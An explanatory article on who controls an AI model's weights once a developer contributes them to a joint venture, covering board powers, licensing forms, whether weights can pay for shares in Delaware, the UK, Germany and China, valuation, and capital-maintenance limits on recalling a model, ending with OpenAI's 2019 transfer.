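# Who controls an AI model once it is contributed to a joint venture

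## What passes when a trained model is put into a joint venture

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together. Each owner makes a capital contribution, which means giving the business money or property in return for a share. Besides cash, typical contributions include assets, intellectual property and staff, according to Lexis+, a legal reference service. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can therefore contribute a trained model. Its partner usually brings cash, customers, data or computing power. Once the model is in the venture, someone has to decide whether to train it further, when to switch it off, how to repair it if it proves dangerous, and how to guard it against theft.

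No frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) is publicly known to have given a joint venture ownership of a model in exchange for shares. SB OAI Japan, which OpenAI and SoftBank companies own equally, sells OpenAI's products, and SoftBank Group (2025) did not mention any transfer of the model itself when it announced the launch. Most of the evidence on who would control a contributed model therefore comes from related areas, such as company law and research on what happens once someone other than the developer has a model's files.

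### Weights

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the model makes mistakes, and the resulting numbers are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The weights contain what the model has learned and are stored in computer files. Leading models need terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND.

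A trained model's weights are files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Unlike a company that puts a factory into a joint venture, a developer that puts in weights still has them unless it deletes its own copies, and nobody at the venture can tell from the delivered files whether it did.

Nearly all of the cost of a model is in producing the weights the first time. Bengio and colleagues put the price of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a copy costs far less. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of the network. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The holder might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models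 while they serve users, notes that a competitor with a copy can reuse the model, alter it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. RAND and *CloakLM* are concerned with theft, but a lawful holder is in at least as good a position, and can use the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

A holder can also alter the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its weights and so its behaviour. Many of a model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with certain requests, also come from training and are stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that researchers have removed such safeguards with relatively few training examples while the model kept its full capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard tests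 often miss the damage. Accidental damage is probably the bigger worry for a joint venture, since the fine-tuning will normally be done by a respectable company adapting the model to its customers.

The model's files do not contain everything the developer knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts weights, a single digital object, with know-how spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and employees' memories. A venture that receives only the weights can run and change the model, but it may have nobody who knows how the developer trained it or where it tends to fail.

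### The company between the owners

Some joint ventures are only contracts, but in the kind discussed here, the developer and its partner hold shares in a separate company, the venture. A share gives its holder votes and a claim on profits, but no ownership of the company's property. The court in *Stewart Livestock Co. v. Ostler* said that someone with a tenth of a corporation's stock "by no means owns one-tenth of the corporate property", and that even all the stockholders together do not own the assets, because the corporation does. Delaware, the American state whose company law many businesses choose, has the same rule for limited liability companies, whose owners are called members. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, a member "has no interest in specific limited liability company property".

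If the venture owns the model's weights, a developer with half of the shares does not own half of the weights. Its shares alone do not entitle it to take a copy of them, retrain the model or switch it off, so it has to act through the company.

The owners of a joint venture control a contributed model first of all through the board. In the United Kingdom, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Who owns the joint venture company?* explains, each shareholder usually appoints directors to a single board, which oversees a management team with authority over daily business. Shareholders may vote in their own interest, but directors have a duty to promote the success of the company for all its members. When the owners fall out, this duty can set a director against the shareholder that appointed them. A director appointed by the developer therefore cannot simply vote as the developer wishes. Some decisions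 about the model might never reach the board, since managers could well treat a routine fine-tuning run as daily business unless the owners had agreed otherwise.

Owners who want more protection than they get from board seats negotiate a list of reserved matters, which are decisions that the venture may take only with the consent of a named owner. The agreement may instead require a set percentage of votes. The subjects that Norton Rose Fulbright lists include the company's constitution, share capital, material contracts, key appointments and major litigation. The list doesn't include retraining or switching off a model, so a developer that cared about either would have to write it in. Even then, the developer could only block a decision by withholding consent. It could not order the venture to act. *Joint Ventures*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, points out that the owners must settle whether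 a failed vote leaves things as they are or triggers a deadlock procedure. If the model is already serving customers, leaving things as they are means that it keeps running.

### Four ways to bring in a model

A developer can make its model available to the venture by assignment, exclusive licence, non-exclusive licence with delivery of the weights, or hosted access. The party that has the files does not always have the legal right to the model.

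| Form | Who holds the files | Who holds the legal right |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The venture, and the developer too unless it deletes its copies | The venture owns the model; the developer keeps only the rights it reserved |
| Exclusive licence | The venture, if the contract provides for delivery; the developer normally keeps a copy | The developer owns the model, but only the venture may use it |
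| Non-exclusive licence with delivery | Both | The developer owns the model; both may use it, and the developer may license it to others |
| Hosted access | The developer | The developer owns the model; the venture has a contractual claim to the service |

Assignment transfers ownership. The European IP Helpdesk's *Your Guide to IP and Contracts* (2021) likens it to a sale and warns that the old owner infringes if it keeps using what it has assigned. A developer that assigned its model outright would therefore need the venture's permission to keep running it for its own customers, even if the files never left the developer's servers. *Frequently asked questions*, from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, adds that assignments generally come without conditions on later use. A developer that wants conditions has to reserve them in the contract or take a licence back from the venture. These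 guides deal with patents, trade marks, copyright and similar rights, and how well a file of weights fits any of those categories is a separate legal question.

A licence lets someone use something that its owner still owns, so it is closer to a rental than a sale. As the European IP Helpdesk defines it, an exclusive licence shuts out even the owner. If the owner may still use the property but may not license it to anyone else, the licence is called "sole". Few developers would want to stop using their own best model, so one that did grant exclusivity would probably limit it to a country or an industry, as licensors commonly do.

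With a non-exclusive licence, the developer gives the venture a copy of the model, goes on using its own and remains free to license others. The European IPR Helpdesk's *Your Guide to IP Commercialisation* (2016) observes that joint venture partners usually license the rights they already own, because the owner can then keep continuous control. This reasoning only partly applies to model weights. The developer keeps legal control, but the venture can copy and alter the files without the developer seeing. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade this. Anyone could download those models, whereas a developer in a joint venture knows which company has the files and can take it to court. A licence should therefore bind a venture better than it binds the general public, but enforcement is still slow and usually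 comes after the breach.

Under hosted access, the venture uses the model over a network while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for access through a particular application such as a chatbot, and separately list access by customers' own software through a programming interface (API). For a joint venture, both can be treated as hosted access because the weights stay with the developer in either case. Customers can still fine-tune some hosted models, and Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of one that can be fine-tuned through an API. Developers have leaned towards hosted access for some time. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it gave its proprietary, unreleased weights to no outside company except Microsoft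 and served everyone else through an API.

The venture could also hold legal title to the weights while the developer continues to host them and so controls whether the model runs.

### Four powers

"Control" of a model covers several powers, which the owners can divide. One of these is control over fine-tuning, which means deciding whether anyone trains the model further, on what data and for what purpose.

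A safety update is a change to a deployed model's weights, filters or monitoring meant to remove a danger. Filters and monitors sit outside the weights, so an operator can often tighten them without retraining. If the danger lies in the weights, however, the update is itself fine-tuning, and a contract that gave fine-tuning to the partner and safety updates to the developer would give both a claim to the same act. Who holds the files also strongly affects whether a fix is installed. Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all users at once, whereas the developer of a publicly released model cannot guarantee that anyone will install it. A venture with its own copy falls between these cases, because the developer still has to persuade a recipient to install the fix, but only one.

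Weight security is both the power and the responsibility to decide who can access the model's files and how to protect them from theft and leaks. In 2024, RAND reported that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. If the developer and the venture each hold a copy, a thief can target the less protected one, so neither can secure the model alone.

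Shutdown means stopping a model from running. People also speak of "shutting down" a model when they mean something else, and it helps to keep the acts apart:

- Stopping the service: the model no longer answers users. The operator can reverse this by loading the same files again.
- Stopping training: engineers halt a fine-tuning run. The version already in service carries on, and the half-trained version stays in storage until someone removes it.
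- Deleting all copies: someone erases the weights everywhere, including backups and fine-tuned versions. If this succeeds, nobody can run the model again without retraining it.

Deletion is by far the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues explain that after a public release, websites can take a model down, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere survive. A joint venture's copies should be fewer and easier to list, but proving that the list is complete is harder, and it may not include the developer's own copies.

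### An example with two equal owners

Suppose a developer contributes weights valued at $600 million and its partner contributes $600 million in cash. Each owns 50% of the venture and names three of its six directors. Lexis+ describes equal nomination rights as common in 50:50 ventures and adds that the chair ordinarily has no casting vote. If the venture is a Delaware corporation, the Delaware Code requires a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting to approve a board decision, unless the company's own rules require more. When all six directors attend, the three votes from one side are not enough to approve a decision.

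Suppose the developer's engineers find that the model gives users dangerous help. If the developer assigned the weights to the venture and reserved no rights, it has three board votes for a safety update and needs a fourth. If the venture instead has hosted access, with the same shareholdings and board, the engineers can install the update that afternoon even if the partner objects, though this may breach the contract.

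There are three main views on who should have final authority over the model. The first is that the venture should, because it owns the model and a company's board controls its property. The second is that the developer should keep ownership and control of the model and license it to the venture. The third is that a safety body or a government must be able to overrule both the developer and its partner, because a dangerous model can harm people who have no shares in the venture.

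## Whether model weights can count as capital

The view that the venture decides because it owns the model assumes that there is a legal right in the weights that the developer can transfer, and that company law accepts that right as payment for shares. Neither question arises when an owner pays in cash. Whether such a right exists in weights is unsettled almost everywhere, and whether it can pay for shares depends on where the owners set up the venture and what kind of company they choose.

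### What right the developer has to give

Copyright protects ordinary software, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that in the United States it probably does not protect model weights. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an algorithm sets the billions of individual numbers. The Office has likened someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the same comparison could fit a developer that trains a model. They add that copyright does not cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, and weights are functional in this sense.

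One objection compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Courts treat copying object code as infringement even though people cannot read it, and anyone who takes a model's weights also copies them number for number. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. This seems right for nearly all of a large model. They concede that developers can sometimes edit particular behaviours by hand, and a court might find some authorship in those edits.

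A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical, because most developers do not own the data, and taking whatever is available on the internet involves little creative selection. The developer might own a few texts that the model has memorised, but to rely on them it would have to argue that models contain copies of their training texts. Authors suing AI companies make that argument, and the companies tend to deny it.

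Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, find no settled precedent on copyright in model weights and think such copyright unlikely. According to *Valuing an AI Asset in M&A*, by the law firm REVERA, weights might in theory count as a computer program or a database in the European Union (EU), but there is no established case law and it would be premature to build a transaction on either. Shao Yongle (2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, a Chinese study of how EU law protects large models, doubts that weights meet the EU's test of originality. The test requires an author's free and creative choices, and a developer does not fully control how its early choices shape the trained model. Patents are a poor substitute because, as Shao explains, the European Patent Office can grant one for a specific technical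 use, such as spotting irregular heartbeats, but the patent covers only that use.

That leaves trade secret law, which REVERA considers the main effective protection for unpublished weights. In the United States and the EU, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well.

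Chinese courts have applied trade secret law to other parts of AI systems. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes a judgment of 25 December 2025 in which the Supreme People's Court found five defendants jointly liable for infringing secrets in a visual recognition system. The secrets were training code and a database of labelled examples, not weights. In another case Han Kun discusses, a company had built a search algorithm entirely from public models. The court still accepted that the choice of models and the ranking of their weights could be secret, because the company had tested ten thousand or more algorithms to find the best combination. Proving such a claim depends on development records, including model selection notes, parameter logs and test data. A venture that received only the weights would not have these records, so it should ask for copies or for a promise that the developer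 will help in any lawsuit.

A trade secret protects its buyer less than a patent would. The venture could sue someone who stole the weights, or an employee who leaked them in breach of a duty, but not a competitor that trained an equally good model on its own. In the EU, as Shao notes, anyone who lawfully obtains a product may also reverse engineer it unless a contract forbids this. Publication ends the protection. If the developer keeps a copy after the assignment and later publishes it, anyone can download the venture's main asset, and the venture is left with only a claim against the developer. The venture's own business can also weaken the secret. REVERA warns that this happens each time a company installs the model on a customer's servers, an arrangement many banks and defence contractors prefer.

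Chinese unfair competition law may also protect a model's weights. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the video company Douyin, which had trained a model to turn users' faces into cartoon characters in real time. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause, rather than under copyright law. Douyin had launched its effect in June 2020, and a rival, Yiruike, launched a very similar one that August. The court considered whether Yiruike could have obtained Douyin's model, how closely the two models' structure and parameters matched, and what evidence there was of separate research. Yiruike could not show that it had developed its model independently, and the court concluded that direct copying was highly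 probable. The Supreme People's Court later chose the dispute as a model case, as National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports, so other Chinese courts will probably follow it.

For a buyer, the Beijing ruling has one advantage over trade secret law. Douyin won even though expert evidence suggested that Yiruike could have extracted the parameters from Douyin's publicly available app. But the court protected a competitor's investment against unfair conduct, and did not declare that Douyin owned its parameters. Shao points out that this protection works only after the harm and only between competitors, and that its outcome is hard to predict. In an earlier dispute between two Chinese internet companies, the trial and appeal courts applied the same test and reached opposite results. It is also unclear whether a venture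 could rely on the ruling if it received the model in exchange for shares and did not pay for the training itself. Its lawyers would have to argue that acquiring a model is also an investment worth protecting.

In practice, a developer that "assigns" its weights gives the venture a copy of the files, any trade secret in them, and a set of promises. The promises matter because assigning a copyright that does not exist transfers nothing. But Henderson and Lemley stress that a contract binds only the parties to it, and that some American courts will not enforce a ban on copying something that copyright does not protect. REVERA advises against relying on a general transfer of "all rights in the software" and recommends a schedule that lists each component, the law that protects it, the location of its files, and their checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed).

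### Whether a licence is enough

Under company law, whether model weights can count as capital depends less on the kind of right contributed than on whether that right has a value and the venture actually receives it. If a licence qualifies, the developer can receive its shares without giving up the model.

Delaware is the most permissive. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board may issue stock for cash or for "any tangible or intangible property or any benefit to the corporation". The state's 1897 constitution allowed stock only for money paid, labour done or property actually acquired, and the legislature removed the matching limits from the statute in 2004. A board can now issue shares in exchange for an assignment of the weights, a licence to them or even hosted access to the model, since each benefits the corporation. The rules for limited liability companies are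 even more flexible. Under section 18-501 of the Delaware Code, *Form of contribution*, a member can contribute a promise to perform services in the future, which would include a promise to run the model for the venture.

Delaware boards were accepting licences as payment for shares long before 2004. In *Pipelife Corporation v. Bedford*, a 1958 case available on the legal site Justia, five partners had obtained a non-exclusive licence for free. They formed a Delaware company, whose board accepted the licence in exchange for 367,000 fully paid shares with a par (face) value of $1 each. Four of the five directors were among the sellers. The case shows only what one board was willing to accept, but a developer that licensed its weights to a venture would be doing something similar. It also shows that the agreed price may have little basis.

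In the United Kingdom, whether model weights can count as capital depends more on the type of company than on the type of right contributed. Shares can be paid for in "money's worth", which includes know-how, and a private company, as most joint ventures are, needs no outside valuation. For a public company, section 593 of the Companies Act 2006 requires an independent valuer to report on any non-cash payment within the six months before the company allots the shares. The report must describe the asset and give the method and date of the valuation, according to the text of section 596 published by Chartered Accountants Ireland. A public company also cannot accept a promise of work or services as payment, so hosted access to a model would probably not qualify.

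Skipping the report can be expensive. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Shares issued on share for share exchange had to be paid up in cash* discusses Zavarco, a public company that was to issue 840 million shares, with a total nominal value of €84 million, to a man in exchange for his shares in a Malaysian company. Because there was no report, the new shares had to be paid up in cash, whether or not the Malaysian shares were worth €84 million. A developer in the same position could contribute its model and still owe the full price of its shares.

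The UK rules for public companies grew out of EU law. Article 46 of *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* (2017) allows subscribed capital to consist "only of assets capable of economic assessment" and excludes promises to perform work or supply services. Article 49 requires a report by one or more independent experts appointed or approved by a court or administrative authority. The directive does not mention licences. A licence with delivery of the weights seems closer to an asset, and hosted access seems closer to a service because the venture would depend on the developer to keep its servers running. These articles apply to public companies, and each member state sets its own rules for private ones.

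Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, considered licences as a contribution to a stock corporation in its *adidas* ruling of 15 May 2000. It held that contractual rights of use have a determinable economic value at least when they run for a fixed term or a definite minimum period. Lawyers apply the same reasoning to the GmbH, the private company that most German joint ventures use. German writers commonly add that the company needs possession of what it is licensed to use, so that the contributor cannot simply take it back. For a model, this suggests a licence combined with delivery of the files.

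For safety, a developer might want the right to end the licence whenever it judges the model dangerous. If it can do so at any time and for any reason, the licence has no definite minimum period, and a German registry court may refuse to accept it as capital. A narrower right, such as one that depends on an independent finding of danger, would probably be less of an obstacle, although a valuer would still have to take it into account. The GmbH must also receive a non-cash contribution in full, at the free disposal of its managers, before it applies for registration. A developer that delivered encrypted weights and kept the only key would struggle to meet that condition.

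China's revised Company Law took effect on 1 July 2024. Article 48 lets shareholders contribute non-cash property, including intellectual property, if it can be valued in money and lawfully transferred, and it requires an appraisal. Article 49 obliges the shareholder to complete the transfer. Since China's Civil Code lists trade secrets among the objects of intellectual property, secret weights should qualify if the developer assigns them. Registration rules in force since February 2025 also let shareholders contribute data, but only where the law provides for its ownership, and Chinese law on who owns data is still incomplete. It is less clear that a licence to use the weights would qualify, because the Company Law refers to transferring property. Some local authorities have accepted rights to use a patent, but registries elsewhere may not do the same for a model.

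| Company | Assignment | Licence with delivery | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation or limited liability company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK private company | Yes | Yes, if worth money | Yes, if worth money |
| UK public company | Yes, with a valuation | Probably, with a valuation | Probably not |
| German GmbH | Yes, if the value can be determined | Yes, at least with a fixed or minimum term | Very doubtful |
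| Chinese limited liability company | Probably, if the weights are secret | Disputed | Very doubtful |

### How to value a model

Valuers use three methods, and they can give very different answers for the same model.

The cost method values a model at what a buyer would have to spend to build an equivalent. Better chips and training methods keep lowering this cost, so a developer that spent $600 million two years ago might be able to match the result today for much less. The valuer should use today's figure, not the developer's original spending. Failed training runs complicate the estimate because a buyer might also need several attempts, or might learn from published research how to succeed the first time.

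The income method adds up the money the model is expected to earn and discounts later years, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. Suppose a valuer expects the model in the example to earn the venture $200 million a year after costs, and discounts at 12% a year. If the model stays competitive for four years, it is worth about $607 million. If a better model makes it unsaleable after two years, it is worth about $338 million. With the same forecast of annual earnings, a two-year disagreement about the model's useful life changes the valuation by roughly $270 million.

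An estimate of two years is not too pessimistic. Shao argues that copyright's 50-year term would be far too long for AI models, and observes that OpenAI replaced its GPT models almost every year between the first and the fifth. An old model can keep some customers after a new one appears, especially where switching is costly, but rarely at the same price.

The market method values an asset by what buyers have paid for similar ones. This works for houses and listed shares, but there is no public deal to compare for a frontier model in a joint venture. Buyers of AI companies pay for staff, customers and computing contracts along with the models, and nobody outside the deal can tell how much of the price was for the weights. Models that anyone can download for free provide a rough check, because a venture will not pay much for a model that is only slightly better. Even a year-old comparison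 may be out of date.

The form of the contribution also affects its price under any of these methods. A non-exclusive licence is worth less than an assignment if the developer can go on selling the same model to the venture's customers. The weights alone are worth less than the weights with the tools that produced them. REVERA describes a buyer without the training tools as receiving only a snapshot, which it cannot develop further. A promise of new versions would hold its value longest, but under the EU directive it probably counts as a service and so cannot form part of a public company's capital. The owners can still agree that the developer will supply updates, but they cannot count that agreement towards the price of the developer's shares.

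The legal timetables were designed for assets that lose value slowly, such as buildings. A UK valuer's report can be almost six months old when the company issues the shares, although the valuer must state that there appears to have been no material change in value since the valuation. When an EU public company increases its capital, Article 70 of the EU directive gives the contributor up to five years to complete the transfer. Because a model can lose value quickly, the owners should fix the version and deliver it within days of the valuation.

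### Who pays if the model was overvalued

Suppose that, in the example with two equal owners, an expert later finds that the $600 million model was worth only $350 million on the day of the contribution. The venture therefore started with assets of $950 million instead of $1.2 billion, and each half was worth $475 million. The partner had lost $125 million, and the developer had received a stake worth $475 million for a model worth $350 million.

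If the venture is a German GmbH and the developer's shares have a nominal value of $600 million (leaving the euro aside), the developer owes the venture $250 million in cash. Under Section 9 of the Limited Liability Companies Act, a shareholder must pay the difference when a non-cash contribution is worth less than the nominal value of its shares, even if the shareholder honestly believed the higher figure. The contribution is valued on the day the venture applies for registration, so the example assumes that the developer contributed the model that day. If the model had been worth $600 million then and a rival product had made it obsolete a month later, the developer would owe nothing. The claim expires ten years after registration, and the owners cannot agree to waive it because it protects creditors.

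Once the developer has paid, the venture has received the full $1.2 billion and the partner's loss disappears. If the developer cannot pay, section 24 of the same act requires the other shareholders to cover the uncollected contribution in proportion to their shares. German lawyers generally apply this rule to overvalued assets as well. Because the venture has only two owners, the partner would owe the whole $250 million. It therefore has good reason to insist on its own valuation before the venture is registered.

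The owners can reduce this liability by treating part of the price as a premium. If they give the developer's shares a nominal value of $100 million and treat the other $500 million as a premium, section 9 gives the venture no claim, because a model worth $350 million covers the nominal value. The venture might still have a claim under the owners' contract. This works less well in a German stock corporation, because the Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that a shareholder there must make up a shortfall in the premium too.

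In a Delaware corporation, nobody owes the $250 million unless there was fraud. The General Corporation Law makes the directors' judgment of value conclusive "in the absence of actual fraud in the transaction", and the shares count as fully paid once the corporation receives the agreed consideration. The expert's later opinion does not change that. If the corporation cannot pay its debts, section 162 of the same law lets creditors pursue a shareholder that has not paid in full for its shares, but a developer that delivered what it promised has paid in full, even if the corporation made a poor bargain. The result would be different if the developer's engineers had falsified the test results the board relied on. Directors who knowingly favoured the owner that appointed them might also face a claim for breach of duty, but that is separate from whether the shares are paid up.

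For a Delaware limited liability company, the agreed value matters most when the developer fails to deliver. Section 18-502 of the Delaware Code, *Liability for contribution* (2012), lets the company demand cash equal to the part of the agreed value that a member has not contributed, unless the owners' agreement provides otherwise. A developer that signs and then refuses to hand over the weights could owe the agreed $600 million, even if the model is worth $350 million. If it delivers the overvalued model, the section does not make it pay the difference.

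A partner in Delaware therefore has to get its protection from the contract. It could ask the developer to guarantee the model's performance, or to accept fewer shares if the model falls short. The General Corporation Law allows the terms of a share issue to depend on outside facts, including another person's determination, so the board could tie the number of shares to an independent valuer's figure or to a test on the day of delivery. If the final figure were $350 million and the partner still paid $600 million, the developer would receive about 37% of the venture instead of 50%, and would probably have fewer seats on the board that decides what happens to its model.

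## The view that the venture controls what it owns

A developer that assigns its weights to a venture has in effect sold them in exchange for shares. On this view, it gives up control of the model just as the partner gives up control of the cash it pays in. In the example with two equal owners, the partner pays $600 million for half of a company because it expects that company to have a model. If the developer could take the model back whenever it liked, the partner might own half of a company that held only the partner's own money.

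The venture's creditors depend on the contribution too. A bank that lends to the venture can normally recover its money only from the venture, because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. In return for that protection, shareholders have to leave their contributions in the company.

Members of a Delaware limited liability company do not own its property (section 18-701 of the state's Limited Liability Company Act). Unless their agreement provides otherwise, they can demand distributions only in cash, whatever they contributed (section 18-605). A developer that left the venture could therefore ask for money but not for the return of the weights it had contributed.

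Leaving the shutdown decision to the board also protects the partner against misuse of safety powers. A developer that sells the same model through its own service and is losing customers to the venture might describe a minor fault as a danger and press for a shutdown. Directors whom the developer appointed would breach their duties to the venture if they voted for a shutdown to help the developer, whereas a developer using its own contractual right would usually owe the venture much less. In a Delaware limited liability company, however, the owners can reduce or remove these duties by agreement, so a partner relying on them should check that the agreement keeps them.

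The venture may also know more than the developer about how customers use the model. It receives their complaints, and an injured customer is likely to sue it first. This argument is weaker for decisions that depend on how the developer trained the model.

### Why the owners cannot simply agree to a recall

Below, "recall" means that the developer takes ownership of the weights back from the venture. The partner might accept a recall clause when the owners sign their agreement, but its consent may not be enough. Many countries have capital maintenance rules, which stop a company from returning contributed assets to its owners at its creditors' expense. The owners cannot waive these rules because the rules protect creditors, who never signed the agreement.

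A court would first ask whether the developer received something of value from the venture because it was a shareholder. Cash, property and a bargain price can all count. The court would then compare the venture's finances with the legal limit for that kind of company. If the transfer broke the limit, the developer would normally have to return what it received or pay for it, and the directors who allowed the transfer might also be liable.

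Suppose the venture in the example borrows $200 million soon after it starts. It now has assets of $1.4 billion and debts of $200 million, so its net assets are $1.2 billion. Before the venture has made any profit, the developer uses a recall clause to take back the model, still worth $600 million, without paying for it. That leaves the venture with assets of $800 million and net assets of $600 million. The lenders can still expect to be repaid, but their safety margin has halved.

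| Venture | Limit on what it may give its owners | Free recall in the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU public company | Net assets may not fall below subscribed capital plus protected reserves | Unlawful if subscribed capital is $1.2 billion |
| UK private company | It may distribute only realised profits, after deducting realised losses | Unlawful, because there are no profits yet |
| German GmbH | Net assets must still cover the share capital | Unlawful if share capital is $1.2 billion, but not if it is $200 million |
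| Chinese limited liability company | Shareholders may not withdraw their contributions | Unlawful without a formal capital reduction |
| Delaware limited liability company | Debts may not exceed the fair value of the assets | Lawful |

The EU limit comes from Article 56 of the directive on company law. The UK limit, in Part 23 of the Companies Act 2006, is stricter for a new business, which may have plenty of cash but no profits. A UK private company can instead reduce its capital, which requires 75% of the votes and a statement by all the directors that the company can pay its debts. The partner could promise its votes in advance, but the company's directors could not properly promise the statement, because they have to judge the company's finances when they make it.

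In Germany, the result depends on how the owners priced their shares. Section 30 of the GmbH Act protects only the assets needed to cover the share capital. If the owners set the share capital at $200 million and treat the other $1 billion as a premium, the section does not prevent the recall, because net assets of $600 million exceed the share capital. A high premium reduces the developer's liability for an overvalued model, but it also makes it easier to take the model back. If a recall breaches section 30 and the developer cannot repay, the other shareholders must cover what the creditors need under section 31, so the partner could lose the model and also have to pay towards the loss.

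Article 53 of China's Company Law forbids shareholders to withdraw their contributions once the company exists, whatever the state of its balance sheet. Directors, supervisors and senior managers who are responsible for a withdrawal are jointly liable with the shareholder for the company's losses. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation of the law covers withdrawals made through transactions with related companies, as well as other withdrawals that skip the legal procedure and harm the company. Even a venture with few debts therefore could not safely hand back its model informally.

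Under Section 18-607 of Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act, the only question is whether the venture's remaining assets cover its debts. In the example, those assets are four times the debts. If the venture had already spent most of its cash and its assets apart from the model were worth $150 million, recalling the model for free would leave the venture $50 million short of covering its debts and would be at least partly unlawful. Even then, the developer would have to repay only if it knew about the breach when it took the model.

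### When a recall would be a return of capital

No published judgment or academic work appears to apply capital maintenance to the recall of an AI model, so the view that a recall can be an unlawful return of capital is inferred from cases about other assets. In *Aveling Barford Ltd v Perion Ltd* (1989), an English company with no distributable profits sold land valued at £650,000 for £350,000 to another company that had the same controlling shareholder. The court treated the sale as an unlawful return of capital. A developer that takes back a valuable model without paying gets better terms than that buyer, so the inference seems sound where the venture owned the model and had no distributable profits.

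The developer could reply that the venture never owned an unrestricted model. If the recall clause was there from the start, the venture received a model it might have to give back, so a recall takes away nothing the venture was entitled to keep. This argument is reasonable if the valuer reduced the model's price to reflect the clause. It is much weaker if the developer received $600 million of shares, the price of a model with no such clause.

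A recall at a fair price is different, because the venture receives equal value for the model it gives up. Section 30 of the GmbH Act permits a payment to a shareholder if the company has a fully recoverable claim of equal value against that shareholder. English courts also allow for honest mistakes about price. In *Progress Property Co Ltd v Moorgarth Group Ltd* (2010), a company had sold a subsidiary to a related company for about £63,000 and later claimed that the subsidiary had been worth around £4 million. The UK Supreme Court upheld the sale because the parties had intended a genuine sale and had misjudged the price.

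The payment has to be something creditors can use. A company's shares in itself are worth nothing to its creditors, so if a developer hands back its shares in exchange for the model, the swap would need to satisfy the separate rules on share buybacks or capital reductions. This applies even though the swap would seem fair to both owners, since it would undo the original deal.

In the UK, accounting rules can let the developer pay less than the market price. If the venture writes off the model's $600 million cost evenly over four years, it records the model at $150 million after three years. Even if another buyer would pay $250 million, section 845 of the Companies Act allows a venture with some distributable profits to sell the model to the developer for $150 million without making a distribution. The directors would still have to explain why that price was in the venture's interest.

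If the developer wants the model back because it is dangerous, a fair price may be low, since nobody would pay $600 million for a model that no customer can safely use. But a developer that could repair the fault in a week would be getting a valuable asset, so a valuer should estimate what a buyer able to make the repair would pay. That estimate may take longer than an emergency allows.

Safety, however, only requires the model to stop running, and the developer does not need to own it for that. If the venture's board stops the service, the venture loses income but keeps the weights, and the developer receives nothing. The developer generally also receives nothing if the board deletes a model it honestly considers too dangerous to keep. Capital maintenance is therefore an obstacle to taking a model back, but hardly ever to switching it off. Owners who want a safety clause could provide for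 an immediate stop and settle any transfer and its price later.

### OpenAI's transfer in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit moved its technology to a for-profit company. Among publicly known cases, this is the closest a frontier lab has come to exchanging its models for shares. The nonprofit controlled the company, so this was not a joint venture between equals, but it is still useful evidence of what happens to a contributor's authority once another company owns its work.

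OpenAI had earlier told the US tax authority that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops", according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that offered investors capped returns. The nonprofit then moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all of its employees to the partnership, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. The transfer probably included the weights of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced a month before the partnership.

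In return, the nonprofit received a capped stake in the partnership. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, describes this stake, without giving a figure, as equal to the fair market value of the assets, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. The nonprofit also had a residual stake, but it would share in residual profits only after the partnership had reached the cap on other returns, which was above $250 billion.

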